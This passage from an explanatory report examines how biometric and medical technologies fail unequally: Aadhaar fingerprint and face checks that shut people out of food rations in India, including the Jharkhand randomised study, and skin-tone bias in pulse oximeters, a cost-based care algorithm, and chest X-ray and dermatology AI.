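In *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026) similarly criticizes Jacksonville police for treating possible matches as grounds for arrest instead of as leads. That criticism would apply whatever the suspect's race. But a biased algorithm determines who is at risk from careless policing. If it returns innocent Asian men more often than innocent white men, and officers are equally careless with both, more innocent Asian men will be arrested.

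### Faces the software cannot find

Before software can compare a face, it has to find the face in the picture and locate features such as the eyes. This step may fail for people with facial differences, such as burns, scars, a missing eye or conditions that change the shape of the face. The software may then produce no similarity score for them, in which case lowering the match threshold does not help.

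Neither the National Physical Laboratory nor NIST reports results for this group. In the laboratory's test of the old police software, the algorithm failed to process one selfie out of 1,015. The testers also marked the position of the eyes by hand in 28 photographs that had given odd results, in some cases because the software had not found the eyes. Nobody is there to do this at an unattended gate or in a phone app. A sample of 401 people has a 67% chance of including no one with a condition that affects one person in 1,000, so the test provides little evidence of how often the problem occurs.

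The way testers count these failures can also hide them. When the software could not process a photograph, the laboratory treated the search as having returned nobody, which counted as correct if the person was not in the database. This makes sense for a police search, where someone whose face the software cannot read is safe from a false match. It would be misleading for a bank's identity check or India's face scans for food rations, where the same failure can turn away someone entitled to the service.

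## What happened when India tied food rations to fingerprints and face scans?

At an Indian ration shop, a false negative is more dangerous than a false positive, whereas the reverse is usually true when police search for a suspect. If the machine fails to recognise the right person, they can be sent home without food. Refusing a benefit to someone entitled to it is called an exclusion error.

India's Public Distribution System provides subsidised grain to about 800 million people through some 550,000 shops. Nearly all of the shops check identity through Aadhaar, a 12-digit number that a government agency, the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), links to a resident's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. About 1.34 billion people have an Aadhaar number, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating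 periodic updation of details and strengthening infrastructure* (2026).

### At the ration shop

Before anyone can use the scanner, the household must link its members' Aadhaar numbers to its ration card, which officials call "seeding". At the shop, the dealer finds the card on a point-of-sale machine and a family member places a finger on the scanner. The machine sends the print and the Aadhaar number to UIDAI, which compares the print with the one stored under that number and answers yes or no. Because this verification checks only one person's record, errors do not multiply with the size of the database as they do in a police search. If the answer is no, the person can try another finger, an iris scan or a one-time password sent to a phone, where the shop offers them.

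The fingerprint match is only one of several steps that can fail. If the scanner, the shop's network connection, the central server and the match each worked on 98% of visits and failed independently, all four would work on only 92% of visits, and the match would cause about a quarter of the failures. *Aadhaar enabled Public Distribution System in Delhi* (Singh and Chhatre, 2018) found that shops' machines often lost contact with the ration server on the busiest days.

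Fingerprint software mostly compares the points where ridges end or fork. Farm work, building work and age wear the ridges down, so a scan contains fewer of these points and the right person may score below the threshold. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Failure of Biometric Authentication* lists worn prints among the causes of failure, along with badly placed fingers and network errors. Training the software on more worn fingers might help somewhat, but it cannot restore missing ridges. In Chen and colleagues' terms, much of this error is noise, and reducing it requires a different measurement.

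Some people cannot give the scanner a usable print. The Wire's *Digital exclusion poor elderly face the brunt of Aadhaar based authentication errors* describes a woman named Oram, whose fingers had bent with age so that she could not lay them flat on the glass. She had tried to enrol again. After her biometric checks failed, she received neither food rations nor her pension for the last 16 months of her life.

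The government recommends face checks for people with worn fingerprints. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Issues in Biometric Verification of Aadhaar Cards* (2025) describes them as especially useful for old people and manual labourers. A face check compares the person's face, instead of a fingerprint, with an identity photograph that may be many years old.

### How often the checks fail

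Recent official statements to parliament give the causes of failure but not the rate. In 2018, UIDAI's chief executive told the Supreme Court that 12% of checks for government services failed, up from 3.6% in 2013. Biometric Update's *Aadhaar authentication rate falls to 88 percent* adds that UIDAI counts a check as successful even if it took several attempts on the same day.

That rule makes a large difference. Suppose 100 people visit a shop. Eighty succeed on their first try, 15 succeed on their third, and five give up after three tries. They made 140 attempts and 45 failed, so the failure rate is 32% by attempt but 5% by person. The lower figure is the better guide to how many people go without food. But it counts the 15 who needed three tries the same as those who needed one, and it leaves out anyone who has stopped coming to the shop.

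Singh and Chhatre found that 1.3% of Delhi's active ration cards, or 19,482, failed authentication in March 2018. Fingerprint checks failed 0.5% of the time and iris checks 2%. One-time passwords, often the fallback for a failed scan, failed 18% of the time. Delhi is a rich city with good phone coverage, so its rates are a poor guide to those in remote villages.

Policy Circle's commentary *Aadhaar authentication failures trigger an invisible exclusion crisis* gives a higher and more recent estimate, that 20.3 million of 312 million monthly biometric checks (6.5%) fail. The article does not identify a document for these totals, and they conflict with its own figure of about 96 million biometric checks a day, or nearly 3 billion a month. The totals also include checks for banking and other services, not just food.

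In July 2025, parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised UIDAI over biometric failures that shut people out of rations and public employment. Members from several parties said that labourers' worn fingerprints and old people's changed irises no longer matched the records. Biometric Update's *High rates of Aadhaar biometric verification failure leads to UIDAI scrutiny* reports that the committee demanded an action plan within six weeks. UIDAI officials acknowledged the problem and said upgrades were under way.

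The following month, a member of parliament asked whether the government had surveyed how many genuine beneficiaries it had refused because of failed checks. The ministry did not mention a survey in its answer. It said that the law forbids any organisation to deny a service to someone who cannot complete an Aadhaar check, and that organisations must offer another way to prove identity. In March 2026, the ministry added that UIDAI does not record the purpose of each check. UIDAI therefore cannot tell from its own data how many failures happened at ration shops or how many ended with a person getting no grain.

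In July 2026, a second parliamentary committee still listed failures among elderly people and manual labourers as a recurring problem. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* (2026), it asked for alternative checks and for systems that work more reliably offline at shops with poor connections. It also recommended drives to verify 29.1 million "suspect" beneficiaries, a total that includes 22 million inactive ration cards. Some of those cards may belong to people who died or moved away, but a card would also become inactive if its holder gave up after repeated failed scans.

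### The Jharkhand experiment

The best measurement of what biometric checks do to people's rations comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, worked with the state government to randomise the order in which 132 sub-districts received biometric scanners. Shops in 87 of them began using the scanners around August 2016, and those in the other 45 followed in May 2017. In between, the researchers surveyed a sample of households from both groups, representing 15.1 million people in 3.3 million households.

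The scanners increased the share of beneficiaries who received nothing in a given month by 2.4 percentage points, or nearly 300,000 people by the study's estimate. The increase is somewhat uncertain because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The losses were concentrated among households that had not linked their ration cards to Aadhaar when the scanners arrived. Beneficiaries also made more wasted trips to the shop, presumably because of failed scans.

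Most of this exclusion therefore came from unlinked ration cards. A household with an unlinked card had no stored fingerprint for the machine to check, so even a perfect matching algorithm would not have helped. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi point out in a critique of the study that unlinked cards tended to belong to poorer, less educated and lower-caste households.

The scanners did not reduce corruption either. The researchers measured leakage, which is

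leakage = grain the government sends to shops − grain that beneficiaries receive

Jharkhand kept sending every shop enough grain for all its cardholders. Suppose a shop gets 1,000 kilograms and hands out 800, so 200 leak. If a family then loses its 20-kilogram ration because the scan fails, the shop still gets 1,000 and the dealer can sell the extra 20, which raises leakage to 220. While shipments stay the same, leakage can fall only if beneficiaries receive more.

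There was also little identity fraud to catch. Citing the study's own data, Drèze and colleagues estimated that no more than 3% of ration cards were fake before the scanners arrived, though about 20% of the grain was not reaching the people it was meant for. Dealers often gave real customers less than they were due, and a fingerprint check can't detect this because it doesn't measure how much rice a customer receives.

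### When the government deducted missing grain

In July 2017, Jharkhand began using the scanners' records to cut food shipments, a policy known as reconciliation. If the records showed that a dealer should still have 500 kilograms in the shop, the government sent 500 kilograms less the following month. It counted all the leftover stock recorded since the scanners arrived. In the sub-districts that got scanners first, the average dealer should have had more than 7.7 tonnes, about a month's supply, but many dealers no longer had it.

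Shipments there fell by about 38% on average, and some dealers told their customers that no grain had come. In the first month, an additional 13% of beneficiaries in these areas received nothing. The study estimates that reconciliation excluded 1.2 to 1.7 million people. The state suspended reconciliation after four months of complaints.

According to the study's summary, 1.5 to 2 million people lost benefits at some point during the reforms. The scanners alone account for fewer than 300,000 of them, and the rest lost their grain when the government cut supplies to the shops. Commentators sometimes attribute the whole number to biometric authentication, as Banerjee (2026) does in *Aadhaar's Success Story Deserves a Closer Look*.

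An example from Drèze and colleagues shows how the two causes can combine. A widow called Olasi lives alone and has fingerprints too rough for the scanner. Before reconciliation, a sympathetic dealer could give her rice anyway, because his next shipment did not depend on the records. After reconciliation, the same rice would count as unsold stock, and the government would deduct it from his next delivery. He would bear that loss even though the scanner works no worse than before.

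Officials in Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards that were not linked to Aadhaar. During 2017, the state gave totals ranging from 300,000 to 1.16 million and described the cards as fake. The survey showed that most belonged to real households. Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl whose family had lost its card, died in September 2017 after prolonged hunger, according to Drèze and colleagues.

### Pain without gain?

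Drèze and colleagues surveyed 890 households in Jharkhand in June 2017 and concluded that the scanners brought "pain without gain". The larger experiment confirmed this for the scanners alone. Both teams agree on that result but disagree about reconciliation.

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar publicly reported that leakage fell, in work subtitled "experimental evidence from India". Drèze and colleagues object that this finding did not come from an experiment. Reconciliation began everywhere at once, so the researchers had to compare the months before and after it. The critics also describe the fall as a one-off recovery of grain that dealers had diverted earlier, and say it caused hunger and confusion. Over the four months, beneficiaries bore 49% of the cut in shipments.

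In their reply, Muralidharan and colleagues concede that they should have made clear which results came from the randomised trial, but they defend the finding with three pieces of evidence. Leakage dropped abruptly in July 2017 for grain but not for sugar, salt or kerosene, which the new policy did not cover. The changes were larger where shops had used the scanners for longer and so had more missing stock on their records. Even before reconciliation began, dealers in those areas expected the future bribe for a shop licence to be 72% lower, which suggests they expected less chance to steal.

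This evidence makes it hard to explain the fall in leakage by anything except reconciliation, but it does not show that the fall would have lasted. The researchers acknowledge that the effect largely faded within three months, as the state granted exemptions. They calculate that leakage would still have fallen, without significant harm to beneficiaries on average, if the government had started every shop with a clean slate. But every shop in the experiment had built up at least two months of records before reconciliation, so the calculation extrapolates to a situation none of them was in. Jharkhand brought the policy back in August 2018, after the study ended.

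### Why Andhra Pradesh did better

The same researchers had earlier run a trial in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, that covered 157 sub-districts and about 19 million people. The state used fingerprint smartcards to pay pensions and wages from a public employment scheme. Leakage fell there too, but beneficiaries received the money that had gone missing, and the government saved nothing.

These cards came from a programme separate from Aadhaar, which began in 2006, three years before Aadhaar existed, and used its own state database. Drèze and colleagues favour smartcards for rations because the technology is simpler and more reliable. Muralidharan and colleagues agree that stock records do not need a live connection to UIDAI, but they doubt that poor connections were the main problem in Jharkhand. Harm there was no greater in areas with poor data coverage, or in shops that had to check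 every print online.

They put more weight on each government's goals. Andhra Pradesh wanted to improve the service and let officials manually override a failed fingerprint check. Jharkhand wanted to save money, and in practice its shops had no override. As a result, a person with worn fingers could still collect a pension in Andhra Pradesh, while a person with an unlinked card lost rice in Jharkhand.

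The overrides are a plausible reason for the difference, but neither trial tested them separately. The programmes also differed in other ways. One paid cash and the other handed out grain, and Andhra Pradesh brought payment agents into the villages, which made collecting money easier for everybody.

### Face scans for mothers and children

India now makes some of its poorest women pass a face check to receive food. The Integrated Child Development Services, a national nutrition programme, supplies take-home rations to pregnant women, new mothers and young children through about 1.4 million local centres called anganwadis. Workers record each handover in a government app, the Poshan Tracker. Face checks became compulsory in July 2025, according to *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India* (Rizwan, 2026), an investigation for the news outlet Decode.

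A woman must first verify her Aadhaar details with a one-time password sent to the phone number linked to her Aadhaar record. A worker then photographs her, and the system compares the picture with her identity photograph. Neelam, a worker in Bihar, asks women to take off their headscarves, wipe away sweat and stand near the doorway, where the light and phone signal are better. One match took her nearly ten minutes. Three pregnant women and five nursing mothers at her centre have lost their places because their faces no longer match their old photographs.

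Pregnancy can darken the skin, and weight loss and hair changes can also alter a face. Preeti, a woman in Bihar whose name Rizwan changed, was nine months pregnant and anaemic in November 2025, and had gone four months without rations. Her identity photograph dated from before her marriage. She had twice travelled four kilometres to update it, and both times staff told her the server was down. She expected her face to change again after the birth, which would make a new photograph out of date too.

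Renu, a woman in Jharkhand, had an eight-year-old photograph on file, and her husband had taken the phone linked to her Aadhaar record to a building site in Delhi. Even if the software had recognised her, she could not have read the password sent to that phone. The programme dropped her name ten weeks after she gave birth.

It is still unclear which software compares the faces. A researcher at Aalto University in Finland examined the app for Decode and found parts of ML Kit, a free Google toolkit. Rizwan's article says that a Google algorithm is deciding who eats. Google replied that ML Kit "does not have facial recognition capabilities" and that the developers who use it are responsible. The toolkit can find a face in a picture but cannot tell whose it is. The Ministry of Women and Child Development told parliament in *Digital Technologies in ICDS Scheme* (2025) that the app encrypts face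 verification requests and responses in transit. This suggests that ML Kit finds the face on the phone and that a different program, probably on a remote server, does the matching.

The ministry says the checks ensure that rations reach only the registered person. A scan could stop a worker from recording that rations went to someone who never came. But the ministry has not published an estimate of how much fraud the checks prevent, or a test of their accuracy on pregnant women. When a member of parliament asked whether people without phones could still receive every service, the ministry replied that the programme has no entry barriers.

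### Counting the people who got no ration

The totals for the face checks come from unnamed ministry sources. By the end of December 2025, 47.3 million people were eligible, 45.1 million had completed the paperwork and 27.9 million had received rations after a face scan, as Madhukalya reports in *2.79 crore anganwadi kids avail benefits of Take-Home Ration scheme*. (A crore is 10 million.)

The percentages printed beside these totals are wrong or belong to different totals. Madhukalya and Rizwan both report that about 91% had done the paperwork and about 53% had received food, but the totals give 95% (45.1 million of 47.3 million) and 59% (27.9 million of 47.3 million). No single number of eligible people would produce both printed percentages, because the first requires about 49 million and the second about 53 million. Madhukalya also describes the 47.3 million as children, while Rizwan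 includes pregnant women and nursing mothers.

If the totals are right, 19.4 million people had not received rations through the face system. About 2.2 million of them had not finished the paperwork, so they had not reached the scan. The other 17.2 million include people whose scans failed, but also people whose centres had no food to give. Many centres in Jharkhand had received no supplies for two months, yet workers there still asked women to come in and be scanned, because the system might otherwise remove them. Rizwan therefore goes too far in writing that nearly half of those eligible were "locked out".

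Some people also received food without passing a scan. Shyamla Devi, who runs one of the Jharkhand centres, had orders to remove at least four children after repeated failures linked to their mothers' records, but she stretched her supplies and kept feeding them. Rizwan's estimate that more than a million women could be affected is a guess, since it assumes that one centre in ten had eight women removed, as Neelam's did.

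Pressure to raise completion rates may make the exclusion harder to see. Workers told Rizwan that supervisors wanted a 100% completion rate and instructed them to replace women whose scans kept failing with others who could pass. Suppose scans fail for four of the 40 women on a centre's list, giving it a completion rate of 90%. If the worker replaces those four with women whose scans succeed, the rate rises to 100%, even though the software has not improved and the four women who were replaced have lost their food.

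After protests by anganwadi workers, an app update on 11 February 2026 let pregnant women and nursing mothers register with a document other than Aadhaar, such as a voter card, bank passbook or ration card, once a supervisor approves it. According to Rizwan, they still have to pass a face check. Renu would no longer need her husband's phone to register. If the system uses a photograph taken at registration for later comparisons, it might match her better than one from eight years ago.

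### Cooking gas and voter cards

Biometric checks have also spread to cooking gas. *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India's digital ID mandatory* (Burt, 2026) describes a rule that has required households to pass a check to get subsidised refills since 1 October 2026. Households buy refills repeatedly, as they do rations, so a person with worn fingerprints may face the same difficulty each time a cylinder runs out.

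Four weeks later, a minister, Rajiv Ranjan Singh, told a workshop in Delhi that Aadhaar would no longer be the basis for government schemes. Governance Now's *The hidden cost of voter-ID link with welfare* (2026) reports a plan to use voter cards instead, and warns that a recent revision of the electoral rolls removed about 130 million names, many of them belonging to Muslims, women and poor people. With voter cards, people would not have to scan their fingerprints, but anyone missing from the rolls could lose their food rations as well as their vote.

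### What better matching could have fixed

Much of the exclusion in these cases would have happened even if the software had recognised every face and finger correctly.

| Who went without | What stood in the way | Would perfect matching have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Oram | Fingers too bent to scan, and no working fallback | No, she needed another kind of check |
| Most of those excluded by Jharkhand's scanners | Ration cards not linked to Aadhaar | No |
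| Jharkhand families with cancelled cards | Officials treated unlinked cards as fake | No |
| People excluded by reconciliation | Shops received less grain | No, for most |
| Preeti | An old photograph, and a server that was down when she tried to replace it | Probably |
| Renu | An old photograph, and a password sent to a phone in Delhi | No |
| Women at centres without supplies | No food to hand out | No |

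The table cannot show how common each cause is across India, because the cases come from one experiment and a few news investigations. Failed matches may be a larger share of the problem now than in 2017, since 99.8% of ration cards are linked to Aadhaar. People with linked cards can still fail a match if their fingerprints become unreadable or their photographs are out of date.

A manual override would have helped Oram, Preeti and Renu, and probably many households with unlinked cards, regardless of why the check failed. It would not have helped people whose shop or centre had no food. To tell these cases apart, the machines would need to record whether each refusal came from an unlinked card, a lost connection, a failed match or a lack of food, and somebody would have to ask people who no longer come why they stopped.

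## What do medical devices and clinical algorithms get wrong, and for whom?

Hospitals use pulse oximeters, fingertip clips that estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. A pulse oximeter is a sensor rather than an AI system, but it calculates its estimate using a rule that its makers fitted to past volunteers, and it gives higher readings for people with darker skin. A program that chose American patients for extra care had a different fault, which was that it predicted cost instead of illness. Programs that diagnose disease from images can fail for several reasons at once, which makes them the hardest to fix.

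### How a pulse oximeter estimates oxygen

The oximeter shines red and infrared light through the finger. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, absorbs more red light when it has no oxygen and more infrared light when it does. Skin, bone and veins also absorb light, but arterial blood pulses with each heartbeat, so the device separates the pulsing part of each signal from the steady part and calculates a ratio:

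R = (pulsing red ÷ steady red) ÷ (pulsing infrared ÷ steady infrared)

To turn R into an oxygen level, manufacturers ask healthy volunteers to breathe air with less and less oxygen, measure the oxygen in samples of their arterial blood, and fit a curve to the results. A common textbook approximation is

oxygen saturation (%) = 110 − 25 × R

An R of 0.48 therefore gives 98%, which is healthy, and an R of 0.88 gives 88%, which is dangerously low.

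Skin pigment can distort oximeter readings because the light-emitting diodes in most oximeters produce a band of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more, which changes the mix of red light that reaches the blood. If each diode produced a single wavelength, pigment would dim the pulsing and steady parts of the signal equally, and its effect should cancel out. In experiments on live pigs, *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found that pigment made the red signal less sensitive to changes in oxygen. Suppose pigment lowers R, the ratio used to calculate oxygen saturation, by 5%. The oximeter then reads 98.6% when the true value is 98%, and 89.1% when it is 88%, so the error grows as the patient's oxygen falls.

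The calibration curve depends on the volunteers' skin pigment. If nearly all of them have light skin, the device's readings will be accurate for light skin and too high for dark skin. With a mixed group of volunteers, the readings would be too low for some people and still too high for others. Testing on people with dark skin reveals the error, but removing it requires a device that measures pigment or uses light that pigment affects less.

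### From race to skin tone

Doctors at the University of Michigan drew wide attention to the problem in 2020 by comparing oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, the true oxygen saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients (88 of 749) and 3.6% of those from white patients (99 of 2,778). In data from intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the rates were 17.0% for Black patients and 6.2% for white patients.

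The doctors had records of race but not of skin colour. The percentages they reported also depend on how common low oxygen was in each group, so the threefold difference does not measure the device's error alone.

Two later studies measured skin tone itself with a spectrophotometer, an instrument that records the light skin reflects. The EquiOx study took 1,760 paired measurements from 631 intensive-care patients in San Francisco. According to the American College of Cardiology's summary, *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025), the typical reading was 1.7 percentage points too low. After adjustment for other factors, readings were about half a point higher for dark skin than for light skin, which made the average for dark skin more accurate. But a fifth of all readings were too high, which can conceal dangerously low oxygen, and these were more common among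 patients with dark skin.

Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five oximeter models that England's health service had given to COVID-19 patients for use at home. They collected 11,018 paired measurements from 903 patients in 24 intensive care units. At the same true oxygen level, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for dark skin than for light skin, depending on the model.

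These small differences had large effects, because the home scheme told patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or lower. When the true level was 92% or less, the worst oximeter model still read above 94% in 62% of measurements for patients with dark skin and 27% for patients with light skin. Other models did much better, with rates as low as about 8% for dark skin, so the choice of oximeter could matter more than the patient's skin tone. But models that missed few cases tended to give more false alarms.

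Martin and colleagues found that false alarms, which can lead to unnecessary oxygen treatment, were less common for patients with dark skin. They therefore reject the simple view that oximeters work worse on dark skin. Their patients were critically ill and may have had poor circulation in their fingers, which is known to worsen the effect of skin pigment, so oximeters may miss low oxygen less often among people at home.

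It is also unclear how much harm results when low oxygen goes undetected. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a review of earlier studies, concludes that this is probably more common among Black patients and that the patients affected fare worse. The review found too few comparable studies to say how much the missed cases widen racial differences in treatment or survival.

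### A standard that can't detect the problem

The international standard for oximeters requires tests on only ten people and does not mention skin tone. It judges accuracy by a single number, the root mean square error, which combines a device's average error with its random error:

root mean square error = √(average error² + random error²)

The standard's measure squares each error, so it doesn't distinguish readings that are too high from readings that are too low. Suppose an oximeter reads 0.75 points too low on average for light skin and 0.75 too high for dark skin, with a random error of 3 points for both. The standard's measure is 3.1 for each group. But if the random errors follow a bell curve and the true level is 92%, the device reads above 94% in 18% of measurements for light skin and 34% for dark skin. Martin and colleagues likewise found no consistent pattern in this measure across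 skin tones, despite the large differences in missed cases.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed better tests in a draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). It recommends testing at least 150 participants with a wide range of skin tones, and it limits how much the average error may vary between skin tones. Martin and colleagues consider the limit too loose. In the range of oxygen levels they studied, it would allow the average error to differ by 1.5 points between light and dark skin, which is about as large as the biggest difference they found.

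The draft dates from January 2025 and is still not in force. In October 2026, the FDA listed the final version among its second-tier priorities for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even once finalized, the guidance will be a recommendation, and according to Healthcare Dive it does not cover "general wellness" oximeters, which include many of those sold in pharmacies and online.

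Manufacturers have been slow to follow voluntary advice before. In 2013, the FDA recommended testing oximeters on a range of skin tones. Sleep Review describes a search of the public summaries for oximeters the agency had cleared. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any term for race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the recommendation. A manufacturer could have run the tests without mentioning them in the summary, but a hospital choosing an oximeter would have no way to know.

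Better hardware may narrow the gap. A laser emits a much narrower band of wavelengths than a diode, so melanin alters the mix of wavelengths less. In a small trial, *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* found almost no difference by pigmentation with a prototype not approved for clinical use, while ordinary oximeters read progressively higher on dark skin as oxygen fell. A theoretical calculation from 2026 suggests such light sources would reduce the risk of undetected low oxygen by 83% for Black patients and by 65% for white patients, who also have some melanin. Medtronic, a large manufacturer, already has FDA clearance for a processor designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones, but its announcement is a sales claim rather than a test result.

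### An error passed on to a diagnosis

The oximeter's errors can also affect other medical rules that use its readings. In sleep apnoea, a person repeatedly stops breathing or breathes too little during sleep. Doctors grade its severity by counting these events, and a common rule counts an event only if the oximeter shows a drop in blood oxygen of at least 4 percentage points. If skin pigment reduces every measured drop by 15%, a real drop of 4.5 points shows up as 3.8 and isn't counted.

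Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports evidence of this from two long-running American studies. Among breathing events identified from airflow, the share that included the 4-point drop in blood oxygen needed to count was 21% lower in Black participants than in white participants in one study and 20% lower in the other. The researchers found no comparable gap when they measured severity by changes in heart rate. The heart-rate measure was also associated with later heart disease or death among Black participants, while the oxygen measure was not significantly associated with either.

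A loss of that size could change someone's diagnosis. Doctors usually class apnoea as moderate from 15 events an hour. If a patient has 18 events an hour that should count, a 20% loss would lower the count to 14.4, and the apnoea would be classed as mild.

The researchers did not measure skin tone, so they cannot be sure that pigment caused the gap. Lead author Ali Azarbarzin argues against setting different diagnostic thresholds by race and wants measurements that are accurate for everyone. Race would also be a crude correction, because skin tone varies widely among Black people.

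### A program that predicted cost instead of illness

American hospitals and insurers offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complicated health needs. Places are limited, so many use software to choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the risk scores from one widely used commercial program with the medical records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital.

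Black patients made up 12% of this group, close to their share of the US population, and the program did not use race as an input. It predicted each patient's future medical costs, and Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs, so an audit that compared its predictions with actual costs would have found little wrong.

Cost is a poor proxy for illness when some people get less care. Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty reaching a doctor, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

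Suppose two patients each have four chronic illnesses, but one patient's care costs $9,000 a year and the other's costs $7,200 because she struggles to get appointments. An algorithm that predicted cost perfectly would rank the second patient lower, and training it on more records of the same kind would not change that.

The hospital automatically considered patients for the extra help if their scores were in the top 3%. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

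The researchers also trained new models on the same inputs to predict different outcomes. When a model predicted cost, 14.1% of the patients in its top 3% were Black. When it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses, the share was 26.7%. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own national data on about 3.7 million patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at the same score by 84%.

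Medical records include only the illnesses that somebody has diagnosed. People who see doctors less often may have more undiagnosed disease, so the corrected label may still underestimate their needs. The 2025 experiments with deliberately wrong labels suggest that labeling errors like this can do more damage than leaving a group out of the training data.

### Missed disease on chest X-rays

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained models on about 700,000 X-rays from three large American collections and counted how often each model labelled a patient "no finding" when the patient's record listed a disease. This error was more common for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. It was even more common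 for some combinations, such as Hispanic women. If a hospital used such a model to decide whose X-ray a radiologist reads first, these patients would wait longer.

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied that the results could have other explanations. The labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports, may have been wrong more often for some groups. Disease rates also differed between groups, which can make error rates differ when the same threshold is used for everyone. These explanations do not help a patient whose disease the program misses, but they affect what a developer should fix.

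A model can also miss disease more often in white patients than in Black patients. In the October 2026 study that looked for unnamed groups of patients, Bissoto and colleagues also compared errors by race. Their model detected 60% of the enlarged hearts in Black patients and 43% of those in white patients. It also raised false alarms in 11% of Black patients without an enlarged heart and 6% of white patients without one. It ranked sick patients above healthy ones almost equally well in both groups (0.86 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance), so the difference in errors came mostly from the model giving Black patients higher scores. This does not show that the gap in the 2021 study has closed, because detecting one disease is a different task from declaring a patient free of disease.

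The type of X-ray made nearly as much difference as race. The model detected 59% of the enlarged hearts when the beam passed from back to front, and 46% when it passed from front to back, a direction that makes the heart look larger than it is. Hospitals often take front-to-back X-rays of patients who are too ill to stand. A group that more often arrives at hospital seriously ill could therefore get worse results because of how its members are X-rayed, rather than because of any difference in their bodies.

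### Skin disease on dark skin

With skin disease, a shortage of suitable photographs is a more convincing explanation. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, tested three programs on 656 photographs of skin conditions diagnosed by biopsy. The table shows how well each program ranked malignant conditions above benign ones. A score of 0.5 is again no better than chance.

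| Program | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Trained on the HAM10000 collection | 0.72 | 0.57 |

All three did poorly even on light skin, partly because the photographs included uncommon diseases, and one was no better than chance on dark skin. Further training on some of the new photographs closed the gap between light and dark skin, but only 48 of the photographs showed a malignant condition on dark skin, so a fairly large difference could have gone unnoticed. Dermatologists, who often label the training data, were also less accurate on dark skin when they had only photographs to judge from, so new photographs need reliable diagnoses if they are to help.

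A program that is equally accurate on light and dark skin may not make the doctors who use it equally accurate on both. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin diseases across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 389 dermatologists and 459 general doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Without help, the dermatologists were right 38% of the time and the general doctors 19%, and both groups were about 4 points less accurate on dark skin. Both improved substantially when they saw suggestions from a program built to be equally accurate on light and dark skin, but the general doctors improved more on light skin, so their gap grew. Even with the wider gap, fewer patients of either skin tone would get a wrong diagnosis.

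### Fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

A developer who uses one hospital's data to correct a gap in performance between patient groups may find the gap again at another hospital. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* with images of skin and eyes and six collections of chest X-rays from different parts of the world. Models whose internal representations contained more information about patients' age, race or sex tended to have larger gaps. The researchers could reduce these gaps with little loss of accuracy when they tested the models on data from the same source as the training data. On data from other hospitals, the models that had been fairest on the original data were often no longer the fairest.

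Programs can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray almost as well as their sex. Jones and Glocker trained programs to tell white from non-white patients, and these scored about 0.94 and 0.95 on two collections of X-rays. A diagnostic model can therefore learn a shortcut, such as assigning a higher risk to patients of one race, even when race isn't recorded.

That shortcut is useful at some hospitals but not others. Suppose that at hospital A, 30% of group 1 and 10% of group 2 have a disease because group 1 has little access to early treatment. A model that learns this difference will make better predictions there. At hospital B, 10% of both groups have the disease, so the same model will raise too many alarms for group 1.

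Jones and Glocker prove a related limit on methods that remove all information about group membership from a model. If the model is used on patients just like those in its training data, removing information that an ordinary model would have used makes predictions worse. Removing it can help only when the new patients differ. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that the models with the least demographic information were often the fairest at other hospitals.

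The right fix also depends on why groups differ. Jones and Glocker give the example of a language model that extracts diagnostic labels from radiologists' reports and makes more mistakes in some languages than in others. Correcting those labels would help, but not if a group differs because local referral rules mean its members are scanned at a later stage of disease. The training data alone does not always reveal the cause, so someone has to know how the hospitals work.

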